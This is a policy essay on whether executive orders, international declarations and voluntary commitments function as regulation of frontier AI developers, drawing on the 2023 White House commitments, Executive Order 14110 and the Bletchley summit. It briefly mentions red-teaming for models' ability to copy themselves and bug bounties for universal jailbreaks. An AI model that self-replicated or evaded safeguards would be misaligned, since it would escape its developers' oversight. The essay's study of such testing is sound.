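# Executive Orders, Declarations and AI Developers: When Informal Government Expectations Act Like Regulation

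## What governments can ask without a law, and how to tell whether it works like regulation

An informal expectation is something a government says it wants a company to do, though the company has no legal duty to do it. Lawyers often classify such requests as soft law, meaning rules and standards that guide conduct but nobody can enforce directly. Governments use informal expectations in many industries, usually where legislation is slow or officials do not yet know what a good rule would be.

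Artificial intelligence fits both descriptions. Since 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom and other governments have asked frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability, to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety policies and show new models to officials before public release. Many of these requests have come in executive orders, international declarations and voluntary commitments, none of which is a statute. Companies have often done what the documents describe, but observers disagree about whether the requests are regulation in effect or the companies were promising what they had already planned to do.

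### What each document can do to a company

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of the term. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, written for the research service of the US Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Most orders direct officials, and they usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee description reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* says more bluntly that orders do not bind the public and that the agencies carrying them out must still obey their own statutes.

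An executive order affects a company through an agency, and only as far as that agency's statute allows. A president can tell a purchasing office what to look for or tell prosecutors which crimes to prioritise. If a statute lets an agency demand information from companies, an order can direct the agency to do so. Lawyers then argue about how much the statute allows. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied in part on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defence, and a paper from the Mercatus Center argues that the Act did not authorise some of the order's provisions.

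Orders are also easy to undo. A later president can generally revoke one, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

A declaration is even weaker for a company. It is a joint statement in which governments set out shared aims without taking on legal obligations. The best-known example in AI is the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries and the European Union backed in November 2023. Companies are not parties to such a declaration, and it creates no legal duty for developers. Even a treaty, which binds the governments that join it, generally needs a national law behind it before it binds a company.

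A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company, usually drafted with a government, that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. It is not normally a contract, but laws against misleading customers or investors apply to what a company says publicly about its own conduct. Although a voluntary commitment looks like the softest of the instruments, it is the only one in which the developer makes a statement in its own name.

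### Why a licence for AI models needs Congress

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until an official approves it. The United States licenses new drugs, aircraft designs and nuclear reactors this way, and in each case Congress gave an agency the power to refuse approval.

A president who tried to create the same system for AI by order alone would face a precedent from 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government defended the seizure under the president's constitutional powers taken together, and did not claim that a statute authorised it. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but it admitted that it had not met them and called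 the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis.

A Supreme Court majority rejected that argument in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and Truman had neither. A president may recommend laws and veto them, but Congress makes them. The government's case was weaker still because Congress had considered seizure as a remedy for strikes in 1947 and rejected it. Later courts have relied on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion, under which presidential power is strongest where Congress has authorised the act, doubtful where Congress has been silent, and weakest where Congress has refused. An AI licence created by executive order would fall into the second category at best.

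Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that no existing statute gives an agency the power to require licenses, and that Congress would have to pass new legislation. They base this on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political weight. They expect, though, that a licensing scheme authorized by statute would probably survive a free-speech challenge.

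Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models, and predicts that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that lacked a plausible statutory basis. The order does not attempt such a scheme. Under section 3(c) of the published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

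All of this rules out a general licence that a court would enforce, but companies may still wait for official approval, which is de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that President Trump has already assumed control over releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without explicit authority from Congress. Judging that claim requires evidence of what companies did and why, which the legal texts don't provide.

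### Six ways a request can still change a product decision

The most obvious way is to threaten developers by hinting at a new statute or at powers officials already hold over exports, mergers, contracts or prosecutions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the developer Anthropic, which could eventually affect other labs, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). The department relied on binding law in that case. The Export Control Reform Act lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. A government that holds such a power can expect developers to take its requests seriously, even when they are unrelated to that power.

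Governments are also customers, and a customer can set terms without any regulatory power. In mid-2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, was considering privacy and security standards for AI companies that want government contracts. A developer that changes a model for one large buyer may find it cheaper to sell the changed model to everyone.

Some precautions are worth taking only if rivals take them too, or only if everyone takes the same one. A government can help by naming a common standard, which can work even if developers don't fear punishment for ignoring it. For example, if officials pick one test of a model's hacking ability, developers can run it and compare results instead of arguing about which test to use.

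Reputational pressure works through praise and embarrassment. In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that officials cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. If it had gone ahead, any company whose leader stayed away would have had to explain the absence to customers, staff and reporters.

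A request can also matter in court years later. If a model helps someone cause serious harm, the victim's lawyer can ask why the developer skipped a test that the government recommended and its competitors ran, and a jury may treat the omission as carelessness. A company's lawyers can foresee this risk even if no official threatens anything.

Finally, lawmakers copy voluntary practices into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write safety protocols, and Bullock (2025) observes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that every frontier developer already writes and publishes protocols of this kind. Such copying gives companies a reason to shape a practice early, but also to be careful about what they volunteer. Frazier and Rozenshtein favour voluntary review of new models but concede that such a programme can become the template for a mandatory one.

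Some of these influences last longer than others. A threat lasts about as long as the official's power and interest do. A test that every laboratory has built into its release process may survive several changes of government, because dropping it would take effort and might look bad.

### The threat in numbers

Of the six, the threat is the easiest to put into arithmetic. Let c be what it costs a company to comply, for instance the revenue it loses by delaying a release. Let L be what a sanction would cost it. The chance of that sanction is p0 if the company refuses and p1 if it complies; p1 may be above zero, since officials sometimes punish companies that cooperated. On average, then, refusing costs p0 × L, while complying costs c + p1 × L. Complying is the cheaper choice when

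c < (p0 − p1) × L

Suppose that for a hypothetical company c is $40 million, p0 is 20%, p1 is 2% and L is $500 million. Refusing costs $100 million on average. Complying costs $50 million on average, of which $40 million is the delay and $10 million the remaining risk. The right-hand side of the inequality is $90 million, which is more than the $40 million delay cost, so the company complies. If the sanction were only $100 million, the right-hand side would fall to $18 million and the company would refuse.

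| Chance of sanction if it refuses (p0) | Chance of sanction if it complies (p1) | Cost of the sanction (L) | (p0 − p1) × L | Decision when c is $40m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | $500m | $90m | Complies |
| 20% | 2% | $100m | $18m | Refuses |
| 20% | 15% | $500m | $25m | Refuses |
| 8% | 2% | $500m | $30m | Refuses |

When p1 is 15%, the sanction is as large as before and just as likely to fall on a company that refuses, but cooperating does little to prevent it, so the threat stops working. In this sense, an arbitrary government is a weak regulator. Axios reported in June 2026 that AI companies, lacking clear rules, could have to deal with personalities and politics as much as policy. If executives come to believe that a sanction depends mainly on whom the government currently favours, they have less reason to spend money on compliance, though more reason to spend it on friendly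 relations.

With p0 at 8%, the threat has lost credibility, as it might after an election or once a bill stalls. At a sanction of $500 million, the tipping point is a p0 of 10%, so quite a small change in political expectations can end compliance that looked stable.

L also varies from company to company. A developer with large foreign sales or federal contracts has more to lose than a start-up with neither, so the same remark from the same official can influence one and not the other. Some companies would lose nothing if the threatened law passed. Just Security cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, so the threat of a law requiring them would put little pressure on it.

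The inequality greatly simplifies the decision by assuming that the company is risk-neutral and that someone there can estimate p0. But officials rarely name the sanction they have in mind, and a nervous board may give in to a vague hint even when the calculation doesn't justify complying.

### Arguments for and against government by threat

The debate over whether officials should work this way predates the AI industry. *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) makes the boldest defence of the practice. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued that the right tool depends on the state of the industry, whereas most legal scholars had treated threats as a symptom of a broken rulemaking process or as plain abuse. When a technology or business model is new and the facts are unclear, an agency that writes a rule turns guesses into long-lasting law, then waits through years of litigation to learn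 whether the rule stands. If the agency does nothing, it gives up public oversight during what may be the formative period. A warning lets it apply pressure now and change its mind later. Wu accepts that the case for threats is much harder to make in settled industries.

The threats Wu defends include warning letters, official speeches and private meetings that give some warning of agency action, but not mere reports or guidelines. One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications they chose. Powell had made no rule, but when a small telephone company called Madison River allegedly blocked internet calls, the FCC opened an investigation. The company paid $15,000 to end it without admitting wrongdoing.

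Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, treats the same episode as a warning. Courts later found, more than once, that the FCC lacked the statutory authority to issue such internet rules, so Madison River had paid to settle a complaint that the agency might well have lost. Brito's main objection is that Wu offers a false choice between a premature rule and doing nothing. Agencies can hold inquiries and workshops, they can start a rulemaking and abandon it, and US law lets them make emergency rules. The FCC opened an inquiry three years after the speech and could have done so earlier. Brito also argues that Wu overestimates regulators' knowledge and public spirit, and that threats let them avoid predictable procedures. He ends with a toy manufacturer that he says the Consumer Product Safety Commission drove out of business with threats.

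AI is close to the kind of industry Wu described, and the reply that agencies should investigate first is weaker for AI than it was for telephone companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention that developers recently released six models within three months. An inquiry on the FCC's timetable would have reported on products that nobody used any more. Even Mark and Scher, who want binding approval rules, worry that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow. But acting quickly does not answer Brito's complaint about accountability. Wu's argument also justifies threats only while the facts are unclear, and officials who find threats convenient have little reason to announce that the facts have become clear.

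Derek Bambauer attacks the practice more broadly in *Against Jawboning* (2015), which examines how governments in the United States press internet companies over the content they carry, using informal measures "at the edge of or outside their authority". He calls this jawboning, a word that now commonly covers any pressure by officials on a private party through requests, criticism or hints of sanctions instead of formal legal action. Bambauer finds the practice widespread and internet intermediaries structurally vulnerable to it. He objects to it on grounds of both constitutional structure and fair process. He proposes legal limits, reputational penalties for the officials involved, more transparency, and a readiness to label jawboning illegitimate.

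Bambauer does, however, distinguish between kinds of government pressure by how much they compel and how clearly an official can point to authority for them. He considers informal regulation more suspect where the constitution restrains government more tightly. *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (2024) proposes that courts examine the threat itself, the authority that would justify it, and the official's power to carry it out. Threat and power correspond roughly to p0 and L in the inequality, which leaves out authority because a threat with no lawful basis can change a company's behaviour just as well as one that has it. Authority bears on whether governments should use threats, which Wu and Bambauer disagree about even though both can accept that threats work.

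Political scientists have studied what makes companies regulate themselves. They use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the possibility that government will step in and legislate. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements by industry in the European Union and asked whether such agreements need that shadow to emerge and to be effective. A familiar view in this literature is that they do, because companies organise themselves when they face a credible threat of legislation.

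Even a credible threat of legislation may not be enough to make self-regulation work. Niclas Meyer studied self-regulation in European intermodal transport, which moves freight in units that pass between different kinds of vehicle. The European Commission made what he considered a very credible threat to legislate, and public bodies had a good deal of control over the private process. Self-regulation still failed, which Meyer calls puzzling. The inequality allows several explanations, including that complying voluntarily cost some firms more than the law would have, or that some firms would not have minded the law. We cannot tell from one case which explanation is right, but it is a reason to look at a company's costs as well as a government's resolve.

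### Four tests, and what the developer would have done anyway

We can test whether an informal expectation works like regulation by comparing it with a binding rule in four ways. A binding rule changes what companies do, attaches serious consequences to refusal, includes some way to check compliance, and applies to everyone in the same position until it is repealed.

The test of changed conduct is whether the developer did something different because of what the government said. The test of refusal is whether a developer that said no lost something, such as a contract, a market or an official's goodwill, or had good reason to expect that it would. If companies can ignore a request without losing anything, the request is advice. The test of checking depends on who checked, and a check by an official with access to the model counts for more than a company's own blog post.

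The last test is whether an expectation binds unwilling developers too and survives a change of minister, as a rule would. Voluntary arrangements often don't cover every developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that earlier testing agreements between a US standards agency and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI did not include all frontier companies, and that the voluntary review in the June 2026 order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

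Changed conduct is by far the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on what the developer would have done had the government said nothing. A signed pledge followed by good behaviour proves very little. Suppose four of ten developers already test their models for dangerous abilities when a government circulates a pledge to run such tests. The four sign at once, since they already do what it requires, and the other six don't sign. A year later, all of the signatories are testing and none of the others are. The pledge appears to have worked perfectly, even though no developer has changed whether it tests.

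Willing firms sign first, so what looks like the effect of the pledge may be a difference between firms that existed before it. The drafting makes this worse, because companies usually help write the commitments they sign and their lawyers won't offer a hard promise when an easy one is available. The text therefore tends to settle on what the signatories already do. For these firms, c in the inequality is zero or negative, so they comply whether L is $500 million or zero.

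Companies may also have their own motives for cooperating. Just Security argues that leading AI firms gain from a partnership with the White House because it lends them the government's legitimacy and helps them keep smaller competitors out. A firm with that motive will sign and comply eagerly. The government's offer then influences the firm through a reward, but the arrangement may restrain it very little.

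Comparing signatories with firms that refused to sign can also understate what the government achieved, because those firms may still copy the practice if their customers now expect it. A pledge to continue an existing practice can matter too, if it stops a company from quietly dropping a costly safeguard when competition gets tougher. That effect is very hard to detect because the company's behavior doesn't change.

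The strongest evidence comes from comparing signatories with similar firms that did not sign, while accounting for how both behaved beforehand. Researchers did this for the pollution pledges of the 1990s. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they often sign the same documents in the same week, so there may be no comparable company that did not sign. That leaves evidence about the timing of particular decisions, such as a company delaying a launch after a call from an official, or lifting a restriction as soon as the pressure eased.

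## The 2023 White House commitments and the Biden executive order

On 21 July 2023 President Biden met seven AI companies at the White House and announced that they had made voluntary commitments on safety. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, shortly after unveiling its AI product, Apple Intelligence.

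In October 2023, between the second and third signings, Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) describes the order as building on the commitments, but the two affected developers quite differently. The commitments were promises with no penalty attached, while a few paragraphs of the order led to a legal duty to report to the government.

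### The eight commitments

The text that the first seven companies signed, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments.
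3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through a "bug bounty" that pays for each report.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images through watermarks or records of where a file came from.
6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail, and which uses are appropriate.
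7. Prioritise research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check. The one on red-teaming lists the dangers to look for, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Others would be hard to break because they are so broad. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, without specifying what powers those teams should have, and in the eighth they commit to building useful AI.

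The July text's model-specific commitments cover only models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they added nothing for existing models. That threshold would have been odd for the September group, since a company like Adobe might never build a model more powerful than GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead applies to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Its language is also softer. Companies were to examine the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information in a manner consistent with privacy law and their contracts.

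The signatories intended their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration openly wanted such regulations. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming.

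Although the 2023 commitments look like a textbook case of companies regulating themselves under threat, the threat was badly designed to make them sign. The White House said it would pursue binding rules whether or not a company signed. Signing therefore barely reduced the chance of the sanction, so p0 and p1 in the earlier inequality were close together, and fear of regulation gave a company little reason to sign. A company might still have signed to gain influence over the coming rules, or to avoid being the one large developer missing from the list.

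### What Executive Order 14110 required, and of whom

Only a small part of the order applied directly to AI developers. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, very powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). These companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests.

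Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run slower than their theoretical maximum, so a training run of this size would take such a cluster weeks.

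This section of the order required companies to report to the government but did not make them wait for approval before releasing a model. Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, a developer had to report results only from tests it had chosen to run. In July 2024 the White House said agencies had finished every task due by then, which would include Commerce's demand for reports.

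In a second group of provisions, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. He relied on a separate statute about economic emergencies. The proposed regulations would not bind the companies until the department finalized them.

Most of the remaining provisions on safety and security assigned tasks to officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidelines for developers, and the Department of Energy was to build tools for testing models. By October 2024, agencies had completed more than one hundred such actions on schedule, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). This is good evidence that a president can direct his own agencies, but little evidence about his influence on developers, who remained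 free to ignore the guidelines.

The Mercatus Center objects to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act partly because earlier administrations had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises.

President Trump ended the dispute on 20 January 2025 by revoking Biden's order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect the reports and the instructions to agencies that were still at work. In a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order on frontier models resemble tasks in Biden's.

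### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and scored all 16 signatories on each one, for a total of 480 scores.

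The researchers used only documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and security policies. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and left out journalism, leaks and outside analysis. When a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship, for example o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

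Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items while their detailed criteria were still taking shape. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial and blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. The two scorers still differed at first on about a quarter of the items, and an official trying to enforce the commitments would have had the same trouble.

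OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The mean was 53.3% in the results section of the full paper, the version used here. Wang and colleagues give 54% in the abstract of the conference version and 52% in the abstract on the conference website.

That mean includes 35 points that companies received by default. Eight companies had no flagship model that produced images or sound, so the researchers gave each of them all four points for watermarking. Palantir got three points for protecting model weights because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Altogether, the companies earned 256 of 480 points. Without the default points, they earned 221 of 445, or just under 50%.

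### The promise to protect model weights

The third commitment, to protect model weights, is among the more serious in the document because someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. To score this commitment, for example, Wang and colleagues divided it into three questions.

| Company | Security measures specific to weights | Programme to detect insider threats | Access limited to staff who need it | Score |
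|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | 100% |
| Ten other companies | No | No | No | 0% |

OpenAI earned its two points by describing secure research environments and an internal system that controls access to the weights. Anthropic mentioned an insider risk programme in a published policy, but lost the third point because it did not say there that its access management tools restrict access to weights in particular. IBM sells such security services to its customers, but got no points because it did not clearly say that it used them for its own models.

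The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero, while the results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir's score. The companies' combined total is 8 out of 48 points (17%) if Palantir is counted as zero, and 11 (22.9%) if its default marks are counted.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, which are its most valuable files. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories how they were meeting their commitments. Schrantz (2025) answered for Amazon, while Google and Inflection went through the eight promises one by one. Inflection,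 which has a zero for protecting weights, wrote that it encrypted them and let only authorised staff with additional background checks handle them. If that is true, Inflection scored zero because it had not made these measures public. But it sent its answer by email sixteen days after the study's cut-off, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

Some other scores were zero for similar reasons. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that the exercises covered the kinds of risk named in the pledge.

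A point can also make a company's practices look better than they were. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each received one for external red-teaming because they had taken part in a public red-teaming challenge. Meta received the point for child protection because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much relevant activity each company had documented than of how safe its practices were.

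### Why the early signatories scored higher

Companies that signed first did much better than those that signed later. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also did much better. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, the month of the first signing, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

| Group | Scores in Wang and colleagues | Mean |
|---|---|---|
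| Signed July 2023, Forum members | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | 74% |
| Signed July 2023, not a member | Inflection 37% | 37% |
| Signed September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| Signed July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Signing early did not necessarily make companies behave better. The six Forum members are also six of the seven July signatories, so the two patterns are largely the same. These six include some of the largest and best-known developers of general-purpose models, with large safety teams that often publish long technical reports. Inflection, the seventh July signatory, scored no better than Adobe. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that the kind of company matters more than when it signed.

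Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also consider whether those companies had more time to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months.

Forum members scored higher partly because of how the scoring worked. They received points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that circulates information on risks, largely because they were members. But these two points out of 30 are worth only about 7 percentage points, and the gap between members and everyone else is 34.

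The larger problem is that nobody scored the companies in June 2023, so OpenAI's 83% could be a rise from 40% or a slight fall. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since a company that wants customers will describe its product. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the one for helping citizens understand AI. This is roughly what one would expect if signatories mostly did what already suited them, although it doesn't rule out that the commitments had some influence.

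### What changed in particular products

Changes to individual products are better evidence of whether the commitments had an effect, because some of them have dates. Bug bounties are a promising place to look, since the commitment asked for something companies could add quickly. In 2023 Google extended its existing programme to reward reports of attacks specific to generative AI, and explained the change in a post called *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. In 2024 Anthropic widened its own bounty to cover universal jailbreaks, which are ways of defeating a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Both changes are what the pledge asked for, and the title of Google's post suggests a connection.

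The new programmes were often narrow. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in the article, said that even a bounty with such gaps arguably met the commitment because the language was so vague. He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for including them. They relied on an OpenAI document from 2023, so a change of policy between the two assessments seems unlikely to explain the disagreement. The assessments probably differ over what counts as a problem with a model.

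Google told the Brennan Center that its red-teaming commitments built on work it had begun in 2014, and it listed newer efforts, including a team that attacks its products to find content-related risks. A general promise to red-team changes little for a company with that history. A better test is whether companies began looking for the unusual dangers listed in the commitments. A year after Microsoft and Meta promised to give significant attention to whether their models could copy themselves, Transformer found that neither company appeared to test for this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. By the end of 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming across all the listed areas.

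The commitment also set no minimum for how long or how thoroughly a company should test. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its GPT-4o model through internal testing in one week. A company could do that and still truthfully say it had red-teamed the model before release.

Watermarking produced the most visible additions. Google extended SynthID, its tool for marking AI-generated images and sound, to text and video. Amazon built invisible watermarks into its Nova image and video models. The eight companies with models of this kind scored 84% on average, higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple, the exception, had said it intended to label AI-generated images but had not shown that it did.

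Others besides the White House were also asking for watermarks. In February 2024, many of the same companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in elections, and Google cited it in its answers on the watermarking commitment. Google, Amazon and several others also sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that was developing a common technical standard. In its answer on information sharing, Google cited the Seoul commitments of May 2024. When one practice satisfies three or four promises, it is hard to attribute the practice to any one of them.

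MIT Technology Review reached a similar view of where companies had made progress when it questioned the first seven after a year and heard back from six. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found more evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on information sharing, public reporting and outside discovery of flaws. The pledge probably sped up or shaped some additions, such as the wider bounties. None of this evidence shows that a company held back a model or delayed a launch because of the pledge.

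### After the revocation

If companies kept their promises mainly to please the Biden administration, some should have lost interest after January 2025. The study by Wang and colleagues cannot show whether they did, because its evidence ends twenty days before the inauguration.

Eight days after Trump revoked the order, Schrantz wrote in Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center that the company continued to invest in safety and security "in line with those commitments", and pointed to red-teaming and watermarks in the Nova models. A statement from a public policy office is weak evidence of what engineers were doing. Still, Amazon could easily have said that the commitments belonged to the previous administration, but did not. The practices it described were also already part of products on sale, and removing a watermark takes work, as adding one does.

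### Refusal, checking and reach

The evidence on changed conduct is mixed, and the commitments do worse on the other three tests. Refusing to sign seems to have had few consequences. Apple stayed out for a year, and when it joined, the administration welcomed it with no sign of a penalty. Breaking a promise carried slightly more risk. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the announcement, but warned that the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

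No official was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments. Academics and reporters did this instead, mostly using documents and answers that the companies supplied. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment. They would also like companies to say what they changed because of the pledge. That would help show what companies would have done without it, though they have an obvious motive to exaggerate.

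The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was stronger on all of these points while it lasted. A company above the threshold had no right to refuse, officials received information that the public did not, and the duty applied whether or not the company had signed anything. The White House commitments, by contrast, covered only their 16 signatories, which did not include xAI or the French developer Mistral, though both later signed the Seoul commitments. But the reporting duty depended on one president's order, which was revoked in January 2025.

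The commitments remained in effect, at least on paper, after the order was revoked, because they last until regulation replaces them. However, the text does not say which government's regulation counts, so a signatory could argue that a state law such as California's SB 53 has already replaced part of what it promised.

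## The Bletchley Declaration and testing before release

While the White House was collecting signatures in 2023, the British government was asking many of the same companies for similar things. It hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and governments issued the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The requests that a developer could act on were in other documents, although people often use the declaration's name for everything that came out of the summit.

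### What 28 countries and the EU agreed

The signatories included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China signed as well.

Most of *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), which the UK government published, is about how AI could help people and what could go wrong. The governments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, as well as some narrower systems with dangerous abilities. They warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agree to study the risks together, to develop policies that may differ by country, and to meet again in 2024.

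Only a short passage of the declaration concerns developers. In it, the governments affirm that companies building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. They also encourage "context-appropriate transparency" about how companies plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

Besides creating no duty, this passage sets no deadline and includes no way to check compliance. The governments did not choose a test, say who should receive the results or appoint anyone to read them. A developer that published a single paragraph could argue that this was appropriate to its context. Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, but it would be hard to write even one for the declaration.

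### Two more specific requests

Before the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Her department then published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which describes nine kinds of practice such a policy might include. Several, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated material, match the White House commitments. Others go further, such as "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. The department let companies choose among the practices and did not require them to adopt any.

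The British government also wanted to test new models before the public could use them. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced in June 2023 that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and several leading developers backed a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before and after release. China was not in this group. The UK government recorded the plan in *Safety Testing: Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023), which is separate from the declaration.

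At the same time, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, building on a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The testing plan did not settle how long before launch a company should hand over a model, how much of the system testers could examine, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

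### Companies published quickly and shared models slowly

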